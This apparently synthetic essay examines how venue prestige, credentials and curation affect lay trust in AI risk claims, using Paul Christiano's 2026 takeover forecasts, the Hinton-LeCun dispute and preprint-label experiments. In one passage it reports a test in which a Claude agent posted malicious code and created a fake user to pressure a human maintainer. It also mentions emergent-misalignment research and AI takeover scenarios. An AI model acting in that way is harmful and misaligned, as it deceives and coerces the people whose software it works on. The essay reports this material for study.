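# How Venue Prestige and Curation Signals Shape Lay Trust in Claims about AI Risk

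## The signals, the channels and what it means to be well calibrated

Venue prestige is the standing of the place where a claim appears, such as a journal, company website, lecture series or newspaper. Curation signals are signs that someone other than the author selected or rated the claim. An AI risk claim is a statement that artificial intelligence causes or may cause serious harm, and it can be an experimental result, a forecast or a recommendation. A lay reader is anyone without the training to check such a claim directly, which on technical questions includes most politicians and journalists. Venue prestige and curation signals affect what the public believes about AI because few people can check these claims themselves.

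In a recent example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series on AI safety, in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) reported the warning for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*, and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives the passage at greater length. Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to put a number on "high", but said the odds over the three years are "something like a coin flip" if developers build as fast as they can.

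A listener who could not follow the technical argument could still draw on other signals. The lecture series had corporate sponsors and a theatre in downtown Toronto. The speaker, Christiano, runs the Alignment Research Center, was technical director of the US AI Safety Institute, and at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. The host, Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Within days, several news outlets had chosen to cover the lecture.

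Each of these is a signal, a feature of a claim's source that a reader uses as evidence of its reliability. Together they contribute to source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a source, whether or not the audience is right. A listener who believes in the three-year risk because Christiano does, without judging the argument, is deferring to him.

### Venue, credential and curation

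The venue is the place where the claim appears, in this case the lecture series. A credential is a mark of standing, such as a degree, post, prize or affiliation, that a person keeps from one venue to the next. Curation is the selection or rating of material by a third party. The AI Safety Foundation's event page, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, lists four members of the series' nominating committee: Hinton, Beth Barnes of the evaluation group METR, Roger Grosse of the Schwartz Reisman Institute and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

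The three don't always occur together. In September 2026 Christiano had already warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), which he published on his own newsletter, with the same credentials but no curator. The three can also overlap in misleading ways. Hinton hosts the lectures, co-founded the foundation that organises them and sits on the committee, so a listener who counts the famous host and the careful selection as two separate endorsements is partly counting Hinton's endorsement twice.

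Whoever reports a claim chooses which of the speaker's credentials the reader sees. Field labelled Christiano "formerly of OpenAI". For Newsweek, Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, introduced him as an OpenAI board member, and a day later Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, led with "an AI safety researcher". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, put the board seat in the headline but noted that Christiano had stressed he spoke as a private citizen. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, used the board seat against him, arguing that a man who believed the warning would not hold a position at the company.

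### How a claim becomes public

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Authors upload preprints to a server such as arXiv, where moderators check whether each one is a scholarly paper and belongs in its chosen category, but do not check the data or the reasoning. In October 2026, Guo, Ye and colleagues released the preprint *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, which reports their experiments on how people judge false claims.

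A journal article begins as the same sort of file. An editor decides whether to send it out for review. If it is sent out, usually two or three researchers write reports on it, the authors revise it, and the editor accepts or rejects it. This takes months and sometimes more than a year. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, where reviewers work to a common deadline and have a few weeks to review a batch of papers. In both systems, reviewers assess the methods and inferences as described in the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiments.

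An AI developer writes, reviews and publishes its own company reports, such as the safety document it issues with a new model. Some developers let outside testers examine a model before release, and those testers may publish separately, but the company decides what its own report contains. In the September statement, Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A report that only insiders could have checked would not meet that standard.

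The organisers of a public talk choose a speaker, who decides what to say, and any checking that follows happens on stage. At the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a panel joined Christiano on each of the first two evenings. The first panel included Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto. The other two panellists on the second evening were AI executives from Manulife and TELUS, both sponsors of the event.

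To appear on a podcast, a guest needs only a host who wants them. The only check is the host's questions, which are limited but can be useful. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published a week after the first lecture, the host asked Christiano how high he would put the risk of takeover within the next six to 12 months. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. Patel also posted a transcript with links, so readers can at least verify what Christiano said.

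A small group drafts an open letter and then collects signatures. The signatories vouch for wording that somebody else wrote, often on a subject outside their specialism, and the organisers check at most that the signatures are real. Even that check can fail, as when early versions of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development listed people who had not signed it.

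Most lay readers meet these claims through journalists, and details change in the retelling. Field called the 2026 lectures "inaugural" and Wells called them the second annual series, although Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures™* (2025) had already numbered the 2025 series as the second. That error is harmless, but Wilkins's opening line contains a more serious one. It applies the coin flip to "the next year or so", whereas Christiano applied it to three years of all-out development. Claims can also pass through more than one outlet. A podcast episode, *How can we prevent AI from becoming a menace?* (2026), took up the 2025 lectures three months after they were delivered. Selection by another gatekeeper does not mean that the material was checked.

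### Experiments, forecasts and catastrophes

How much any signal can be worth depends on whether anyone will ever find out if the claim was right.

Experimental results are the easiest case. Owain Evans, the 2025 Hinton lecturer, spoke about what he calls "emergent misalignment", according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*. Researchers train a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and it starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Another team can train a similar model on the same data and see whether the effect appears. Field relates a similar kind of claim from Christiano's lecture, that a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code and then created a fake user to pressure the software's human maintainer. A lay reader cannot repeat the test, but people with access to the model can, and a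 journal or a journalist can ask whether they have.

Some forecasts resolve on a known date. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a disagreement between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both long-standing writers on AI risk, about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, as Christiano confirmed. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability, so by their scoring he earned one "bit" of credit, the base-2 logarithm of two. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have earned the logarithm of 92/84, about an eighth of a bit. Christiano has since told Patel that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. That forecast can be scored by November 2027 if development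 has not slowed and people can agree on what counts as superintelligence.

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of takeover over the next year at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so the odds shift toward the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 24 such years in a row to shift them tenfold. A takeover would shift them tenfold toward the first forecaster at once, but too late for anyone to use the information. Christiano and Yudkowsky had this problem when they looked for more to bet on and could not find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". The coin-flip forecast over three years is easier to test than the 10% forecast over one, but it applies only if development goes ahead unrestrained, and the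 listener has to decide how to respond during those same three years.

Recommendations depend on the other claims. Christiano's advice that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security is based on both observed break-ins and the takeover forecast, but others can verify only the break-ins.

### Trust, discernment and calibration

Suppose six of ten AI risk claims are sound, and a badge of quality, such as acceptance by a respected journal, appears on four of the six sound claims and one of the four unsound ones. The badge's likelihood ratio, meaning how much more often it accompanies sound claims than unsound ones, is 4/6 divided by 1/4, or about 2.7. Before looking for the badge, a reader should hold odds of six to four that a claim is sound. If the claim has the badge, multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives four to one, or 80% confidence.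 Only two of the five claims without the badge are sound, so confidence in one of those should be 40%.

Overall trust is the reader's average confidence across all ten claims. Discernment is trusting sound claims more than unsound ones, and researchers usually measure it as average confidence in the sound claims minus average confidence in the unsound ones. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a reader is well calibrated, four in five of the claims they rate at 80% are sound. The last column of the table shows the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the reader's confidence and the truth (1 for sound, 0 for unsound), so lower is better.

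| Reader | Confidence with badge | Confidence without badge | Overall trust | Discernment (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the badge | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Weighs the badge correctly | 80% | 40% | 60% | 17 | 0.20 |
| Same reader, after a general warning about hype | 60% | 20% | 40% | 17 | 0.24 |
| Same reader, after general reassurance | 100% | 60% | 80% | 17 | 0.24 |
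| Treats the badge as proof | 100% | 20% | 60% | 33 | 0.24 |

The reader who ignores the badge is perfectly calibrated, since six in ten claims are sound, but cannot tell which ones. Raising or lowering trust in every claim by 20 points does not change discernment. It also ruins the calibration of a reader who had it right, leaving that reader with the same Brier score as someone who cannot tell the claims apart. A general shift does help a reader who was too trusting or too suspicious, but it does not teach that reader which claims to believe.

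Most of the experimental evidence on discernment comes from news headlines. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. They were also better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, a smaller bias of 0.32. If people treat AI risk claims the same way, blanket warnings would add to their existing bias towards doubt. That assumption is quite uncertain, because fact-checked headlines are mostly about politics and health and are known to be true or false.

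The two measures can easily diverge, as studies of interventions against misinformation show. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The interventions reduced false beliefs but also increased general doubt. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend, in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, that researchers show people both true and false content and test how well they tell them apart.

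The last row of the table points to a weakness in discernment, the usual measure. The reader who treats the badge as proof has twice the discernment of the one who weighs it correctly, but a worse Brier score. This reader sorts the claims no better and holds more extreme opinions about them. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they briefed a language model, answering as simulated US adults, on the persuasion tricks common in misinformation. Adding a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false widened the gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims from 1.61 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale, but hardly changed its ability to rank true claims above false ones.

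### Stand-ins for a missing outcome

Calibration in the strict sense needs outcomes, and for the most important AI risk claims there are none. Researchers therefore fall back on substitutes.

The most common approach is to test people on claims that fact-checkers have already settled. Each claim then has a clear right answer, but the sample is unusual. In the 214,646 fact-checked claims that Guo and colleagues collected, politics and government made up nearly 30% and health 17%, while science and technology were among the smaller topics. The mix of true and false claims also matters. The human participants in their experiment each saw seven true claims and 13 false ones, so anyone who rejected every claim would have been right 13 times out of 20.

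Another substitute is to rate the source and apply that rating to every claim it publishes. In a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Christiano put the overall probability of AI takeover at 22%. Longterm Wiki, a site that catalogues writing on AI risk, gives the post three out of five for credibility, a score it describes as "inherited from publication venue". This method takes little effort and may work on average, but it cannot show whether venues deserve trust, because judging claims by their venue's reputation automatically makes readers who defer to the venue look well calibrated.

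Measuring calibration by agreement with experts is circular in the same way when the signal is a credential. Experts also disagree about AI takeover, so the result depends on whom the researcher counts as an expert.

A forecaster's record on questions that did resolve is better evidence, because those forecasts can be checked against what happened. That is why it makes sense to consult superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate short-term forecasts and not for subject expertise. But accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Christiano described the olympiad bet as "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. It would be rash to discount his views on takeover much because of that bet, or to treat accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark results as proof of insight into the end of human control.

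Researchers can also check whether a person's probabilities fit together. Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover within a year was about 10%, while Wilkins quotes him in Toronto as giving "maybe 20 percent" to being dead, enslaved or caught in collateral damage within a year. The two figures are compatible, since the second covers more outcomes. But a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong about everything. Researchers who use reciprocal scoring can also miss errors, because they reward forecasters for predicting another skilled group's answers, even when both groups make the same mistake.

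## Theory of when a signal of reliability deserves trust

When two experts contradict each other, a lay reader cannot settle the matter by examining the evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether the reader can still have good reason to trust one of them more. The philosopher John Hardwig had described lay trust in experts as blind, but Goldman thought readers could sometimes do better and listed five kinds of evidence they might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, third parties' assessments of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

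### Five kinds of evidence and one dispute

The disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun is a good test of the list. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. In October 2024 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." Two months later Hinton estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years.

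Hinton argues that more control would help an AI system pursue almost any goal, and that people have little experience of controlling things more intelligent than themselves. LeCun answers that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives, and that language models are far from human understanding. To judge these arguments directly, a reader must know whether the premises are true and how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if outsiders can check it and esoteric if they cannot. Anyone can consider whether less intelligent animals control more intelligent ones, but much of the dispute depends on whether the comparison holds for a trained neural network, which is an esoteric question.

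Goldman also describes an indirect way to judge experts. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the reader can infer, even without following the content, that the first probably knows more. This doesn't help readers choose between Hinton and LeCun, because both have answers. The method can also mislead readers. Goldman admits that a well-coached witness may look better informed than an honest one, and Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

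Signatures on a public letter are a poor sample of expert opinion, because people who consider a risk negligible have less reason to organise a letter about it. This weakens the apparent expert support for Hinton over LeCun. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

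Credentials do not distinguish the two. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of recorded agreement, since established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those authorities consider fundamental. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but the committee awarded it for work that made machine learning possible, and someone who is good at designing neural networks is not necessarily good at forecasting their effects on society.

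Hinton's interests give slightly less reason to doubt him than LeCun's do. LeCun was working for a company with a great deal of money at stake in public confidence in AI, while Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Both men's interests have since become more complicated, because LeCun has founded a company that pursues an alternative to large language models and Hinton has tied his reputation and a foundation to his warning about AI.

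Goldman considers track records potentially the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess now (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Both scientists backed neural networks for decades while much of the field doubted them, and everyone can now see that the networks work. This is real evidence of their expertise, but neither has a track record on whether AI systems escape human control.

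The five tests therefore leave a careful reader roughly where they started, perhaps leaning slightly towards Hinton because of the difference in interests in 2024. This fits Goldman's assessment of the overall result as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

### What a venue's acceptance is worth

A venue's acceptance works like the badge of quality in the earlier example. The reader multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is Bayes' rule in odds form. Suppose a reader thinks a new paper on AI risk is as likely to be sound as unsound, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a venue accepts 60% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones.

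| What the reader learns or assumes | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the paper is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The venue accepted the paper | 60/30 = 2 | 67% |
| The venue accepted it, and the reader wrongly thinks the ratio is 9 to 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Two outlets repeat the accepted paper, and the reader wrongly counts them as two independent signals | 2 × 2 = 4 | 80% |
| The venue rejected the paper | 40/70 = 0.57 | 36% |
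| The paper is not in the venue, and only a fifth of authors submit there | 88/94 = 0.94 | 48% |

A third of the papers this venue accepts from such a pool are unsound. A reader who is 90% confident that each one is sound expects a tenth to be unsound, so they will be wrong more than three times as often as they expect.

Prestige is a poor guide to how much more likely a venue is to accept a sound paper than an unsound one, because prestige often comes from rejecting many papers. A venue that accepted 6% of sound papers and 3% of unsound ones would be ten times as selective as one that accepted 60% and 30%, but both would accept sound papers at twice the rate of unsound ones. A rejection from the more selective venue would lower confidence that a paper is sound only from 50% to 49%.

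Readers seldom learn that a paper was rejected and notice only that it has not appeared in a well-known venue. If a fifth of papers are submitted, a sound paper has a 12% chance of appearing there (a fifth of 60%) and an unsound one has a 6% chance, so 88% of sound papers and 94% of unsound ones are absent. This assumes that sound and unsound papers are submitted equally often. If 30% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones were submitted, absence would lower confidence to 46%, and acceptance would raise it to 86%. Acceptance is therefore stronger evidence in a field where good work is normally submitted to the venue.

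The reader's prior belief matters as much as the signal. If the reader gives a startling claim a 10% chance of being sound, the same acceptance raises that only to 18%. Two people who disagree about AI takeover can therefore both respond correctly to the same publication and still disagree afterwards. The ratio can also differ between kinds of claim. Reviewers can find a flaw in an experiment's design, but they can check only the method of a 30-year forecast, so acceptance by a venue that sorts experiments well may be much weaker evidence for a forecast.

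### Why counting heads can fail

The 80% in the table comes from treating an echo as a second opinion. Goldman has a proof that covers this case. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y blindly follows a guru, X, then Y is certain to agree with X's claim H whether H is true or false. Both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, provided that the figure is 40% whether H is true or false. Y's agreement supports H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false.

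A newspaper that reprints a press release is a follower. If its reporter first makes calls to check the story, and the paper then runs 90% of the sound stories and 60% of the unsound ones, the ratio is 1.5 and confidence should rise from 67% to 75%. A second laboratory that repeats an experiment can add a lot, while a second signature on an open letter may add very little. Five independent experts, each with a ratio of two, would bring a reader from 50% to 97%, but one such expert with four followers would bring the reader only to 67%.

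A small group can therefore deserve more belief than a large one. Goldman's example is that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, they would not deserve more belief, because they depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The argument treats the leader's reliability as known, but a novice usually does not know it. If competent followers had a choice of leaders and picked this one, their choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

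Levy argues that a novice cannot easily tell whether a consensus is groupthink. Scientists depend on each other all the time for data, methods and judgements about which lines of research are dead ends, and how much dependence is healthy varies between subfields, so outsiders who dislike a consensus can always call it groupthink. Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, argues that lay people can and should examine how experts reached a consensus. How realistic that is depends on the case. Anyone can discover that five news stories about AI takeover all go back to one lecture, but it takes much more knowledge to discover that five researchers share a mistaken assumption because they learned it from the same supervisor.

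### When the speaker gains from being believed

Suppose that a disinterested expert warns of 60% of real dangers and 30% of imaginary ones. As with the venue, a warning should raise a reader's confidence that the danger is real from 50% to 67%. Now suppose that the expert profits from alarm and also issues warnings in half the cases where an honest judgement would be "no danger". Warnings then accompany 80% of real dangers and 65% of imaginary ones. The ratio between these rates falls from 2 to about 1.2, and a warning should raise the reader's confidence only to 55%.

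If the same expert says that there is no danger, the reader should take that as seriously as they would without the profit motive. The expert now says it about 20% of real dangers and 35% of imaginary ones, which is the same ratio as 40 to 70, so the reader's confidence that the danger is real should still fall to 36%. An interest makes a statement less credible only when the statement serves that interest. Readers should therefore discount a developer's assurance that its model is safe, but not its admission that the model misbehaved in testing.

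Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how large such effects may be. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups had studied equally good drugs, company sponsorship would have turned about 87% of otherwise unfavourable conclusions into favourable ones. The true effect is probably smaller, because companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising.

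In debates about AI risk, it is often unclear which claims serve a speaker's interests. A developer can gain by reassuring people, which keeps regulators away, but also by alarming them, which makes its product sound powerful. A safety researcher whose grants depend on public concern has an interest too. Levy notes that scientists compete for grants and prestige, so each side in a dispute can accuse the other of bias with some justification. Goldman is more worried about biases that a whole field shares, for example when researchers overstate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. If everyone in the field has the same incentive, comparing one expert with another will not reveal the bias.

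Funders can also mislead people without anyone saying something false. Levy recalls that the tobacco industry paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A reader who checked each paper would have found nothing wrong, because the bias lay in the choice of what to study.

### How readers actually weigh a source

Few people know a venue's acceptance rates, let alone its likelihood ratio. People rely instead on the source's credibility, and philosophers disagree about how far credibility can differ from expertise. Watson (2025) rejects an argument by Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik that nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as an expert.

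*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, published by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss in 1951, reports the classic experiment. Students read identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, an article on whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, trusted sources persuaded a net 23% of readers and distrusted sources about 7%, although both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Readers seemed to remember the content but no longer connect it with the source. In a similar experiment in 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some listeners who had spoken, and the difference returned.

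The 1951 figures are probably too large for most AI risk claims, because Oppenheimer and Pravda differed much more in credibility than, say, a conference paper and a preprint do. The fading of the effect is more useful here, since someone who hears an alarming forecast on a podcast may discount the guest at the time and half believe the forecast a month later.

Two theories from the 1980s describe when the source of a claim matters most. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people can be persuaded by a central route, thinking through the arguments, or by a peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar, but allows both processes to run at once. People think through the arguments when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague played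 students a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students who thought the exam would apply to them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

A reader who believes that AI could kill everyone within a few years should be as motivated as any student facing an exam, but still lacks the ability to evaluate the arguments, so motivation alone will not put that reader on the central route. A 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran suggests that the source may sway such a reader anyway. Participants received ambiguous information about an answering machine, attributed either to a respected consumer magazine or to a discount store. The source affected even those with a strong reason to think carefully, partly by changing how they interpreted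 the information. Like someone who counts two outlets' reports of one paper as separate evidence, a reader in this position counts the source twice, once as a reason to believe the claim and again when it makes the arguments seem stronger.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They check whether a speaker seems competent and honest, and whether a claim fits with what they already believe. The second check is weak for claims about AI risk, because most people have few well-founded beliefs about how neural networks behave, and some of their beliefs come from films.

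Sperber's *The Guru Effect*, also from 2010, describes one way vigilance goes wrong. Readers normally assume that a writer they respect has something worthwhile to say. When they meet an obscure passage, they work to find a meaning in it and then take the difficulty as a sign of depth. Their fellow admirers do the same, and each takes the others' respect as confirmation. Sperber was thinking mainly of philosophers, though experimenters have since tested the idea with nonsense attributed to a scientist. The same effect can easily occur with technical writing on AI. Obscurity alone is not a reason to believe a paper, or to disbelieve it, since some of this writing is hard to follow because its subject is hard.

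### The case for deference

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that someone with a high-school education and a web browser can judge whom to believe. The reader first ranks people by expertise, from lay people through scientists in other fields to active researchers and the leaders of the field. The reader then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or misleading statistics, and asks whether the experts answer to their peers. Anderson marks down those who avoid peer review, go to the press before making their case to experts, or keep repeating a claim without replying to a public refutation of it. A reader can notice that last fault without understanding the subject. For example, an opponent who merely repeats that no transitional fossils exist has not replied to a palaeontologist who lists a series of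 fossils between land mammals and whales.

Anderson advises lay people to accept a consensus among trustworthy experts, even if a few dissent, and to suspend judgement until there is one. Anderson tried the method on global warming and found that the top results of a simple web search were enough, since they led to a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In journalism, a paper from the Reuters Institute (2026) includes Anderson's criteria among its rules of thumb for deciding whom to trust.

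The method works less well on AI takeover. There is no consensus, so Anderson's advice is to suspend judgement. That is a reasonable rule for belief, but it gives a legislator no guidance on what to do in the meantime. The test about avoiding peer review would also count against many people on every side, since AI researchers routinely argue in preprints, newsletters and interviews. Absence from a venue that few authors use is weak evidence, as the 48% in the table shows. Whether someone answers critics is a better test, because a reader can apply it wherever the argument takes place.

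Levy agrees that lists like Goldman's and Anderson's describe how people choose experts, but denies that people who trust the wrong experts can use these lists to find better ones. Both sides of a lasting dispute usually have impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported climate sceptics, and groups that reject a consensus set up their own institutions and prizes. Track records are often just as hard to judge. A driver can tell that new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. AI safety has the same problem. If a developer takes precautions and a year passes without disaster, that does not show whether the precautions were necessary.

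Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, whether from major universities to their professors or from a dissident network to its doctors. Deciding independently which experts are right would take expertise, so people should defer to good sources, as scientists do outside their own specialism. Levy concedes that "trust well" may not be useful advice but maintains that it is correct.

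It is of little use to the many readers who have not yet decided which institutions to trust on AI. Levy also suggests that if a track record could settle a lasting dispute, people would already have used it. That is plausible for climate change, which has been in the news for decades, but less so for AI risk, where researchers make new claims every week and readers have had little time to compare old forecasts with what happened.

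### The case against relying on it

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen explains why deference is safer in some fields than in others. A field is "obvious" if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. Aeroplanes rarely crash, so a passenger has reason to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give each other. A field is "subtle" if only experts can tell good work from bad. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. A subtle field with no such link to an obvious one is a cognitive island, where a person already needs expertise to recognise an expert. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

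Building AI systems is an obvious field, since anyone can see that a chatbot works. Forecasting whether AI will escape human control looks much more like an island, because nobody needs a takeover forecast to build a chatbot, so a working chatbot doesn't support the forecast. Particle physics, by contrast, earns trust because engineers need it to build reactors. Some safety research is also needed for products that work. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to create, in products that millions of people can try. This is a good reason to trust Christiano on how to train models, but a weaker one to trust him on where the training will lead.

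People on an island risk what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone who starts out thinking that AI takeover is absurd will find the experts who dismiss it more sensible, and their testimony will strengthen that belief. Someone who starts out frightened can become more frightened by the same process, and neither person has to be lazy or dishonest for this to happen.

Nguyen thinks experts on islands can still be useful, because people with partial knowledge can recognise someone who knows more. For instance, they might notice that an adviser repeatedly gives arguments they later accept as better than their own. A lay reader could use that test if they were willing to follow the debate on AI risk for months, but not if they read only one headline.

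Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical about experts in general, and cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. Mizrahi adds that experts have much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. These are serious objections to deferring to experts on long-range forecasts, but much weaker objections to deferring to them on whether a model leaked a password in a test, which an expert can check directly.

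Experts can also pass judgement in fields where they lack expertise, which Ballantyne (2018) calls *epistemic trespassing*. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such benefit, and Pauling accused them of fraud. Readers had reason for caution both because Pauling was outside his field and because vitamin manufacturers financed his campaign.

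Whether AI will take over is what Ballantyne calls a hybridised question, one that requires evidence or skills from several fields, which here would include machine learning, computer security, economics and politics. No one is an expert in all of them, so a ban on trespassing that confined Hinton and LeCun to neural networks would silence everyone else too. Ballantyne concludes that people should be much less confident about such questions. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, add that trespassers can justify themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they have a good sense of when and to whom they should defer. A lay reader can look for signs of that sense. An AI researcher who cites economists on the economic part of an argument deserves more trust on that part than one who improvises.

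Levy proposes improving the signals instead of asking readers to become better judges. When trade grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and regulations to assure buyers that sellers were reliable, and Levy wants equivalents for information. Nguyen's account suggests that this would only partly work for AI risk, because everyone will accept a rating only if they accept the test behind it. Someone could build such a test for experimental results and short-term forecasts, where outsiders can eventually see who was right. For forecasts of AI takeover, people who find the idea plausible and people who find it absurd would disagree about whom to certify.

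## Experiments on preprint and peer-review labels

One easy way to improve the signals around a new paper is to tell readers when it has not been peer reviewed. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested such labels on lay readers, using psychology findings and news about COVID-19 vaccines rather than AI papers. They measured how much readers trusted a finding, not whether the label helped them tell sound findings from unsound ones.

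### Five studies of an explanation

In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) first looked at what readers of a preprint normally see. Of 200 recent preprints on two servers that psychologists and other social scientists use, 27.5% included a statement that they were preprints and 15.5% a statement that they had not been peer reviewed. None explained that peer review is a quality check.

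The researchers then ran five experiments in Germany and the United States. In all but the third, participants read short descriptions of five findings, such as that poverty drains people's attention and that people dislike doing nothing, and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 7. Some participants were told that the findings came from preprints, others that they came from peer-reviewed articles. The groups rated the same findings, all of which had in fact appeared in Nature or Science.

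Study 1 used German students and people recruited through social media, who saw the word "preprint" or "peer-reviewed" with no explanation. Study 2 repeated this with Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In both studies, the preprint group's average was 0.15 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Study 3 added an explanation of peer review, which German participants read before rating preprints and reviewed articles in general, side by side. They read that other scientists anonymously review the articles submitted to a journal, suggest improvements and argue for or against publication. They also read that peer review is the gold standard and is meant to ensure high quality, and that some authors now post preprints without it because it can take months. In Study 4, German students read the same explanation but rated the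 five specific findings, and each student saw only one kind of label.

In Study 5, also run on Mechanical Turk, the researchers shortened the explanation to three sentences. It said that independent researchers usually evaluate an article's quality and speak for or against publishing it, and that this article had not (yet) gone through that standard procedure. One group read the explanation as a note from the preprint's authors, and another read it with no source named. A third group read only that the findings were preprints and that preprints are not peer reviewed.

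| Study | People analysed | What the preprint group learned | Reviewed articles | Preprints | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204, Germany | The word "preprint" | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 466, US | The word "preprint" | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 52, Germany | Full explanation, both kinds rated side by side | 5.63 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
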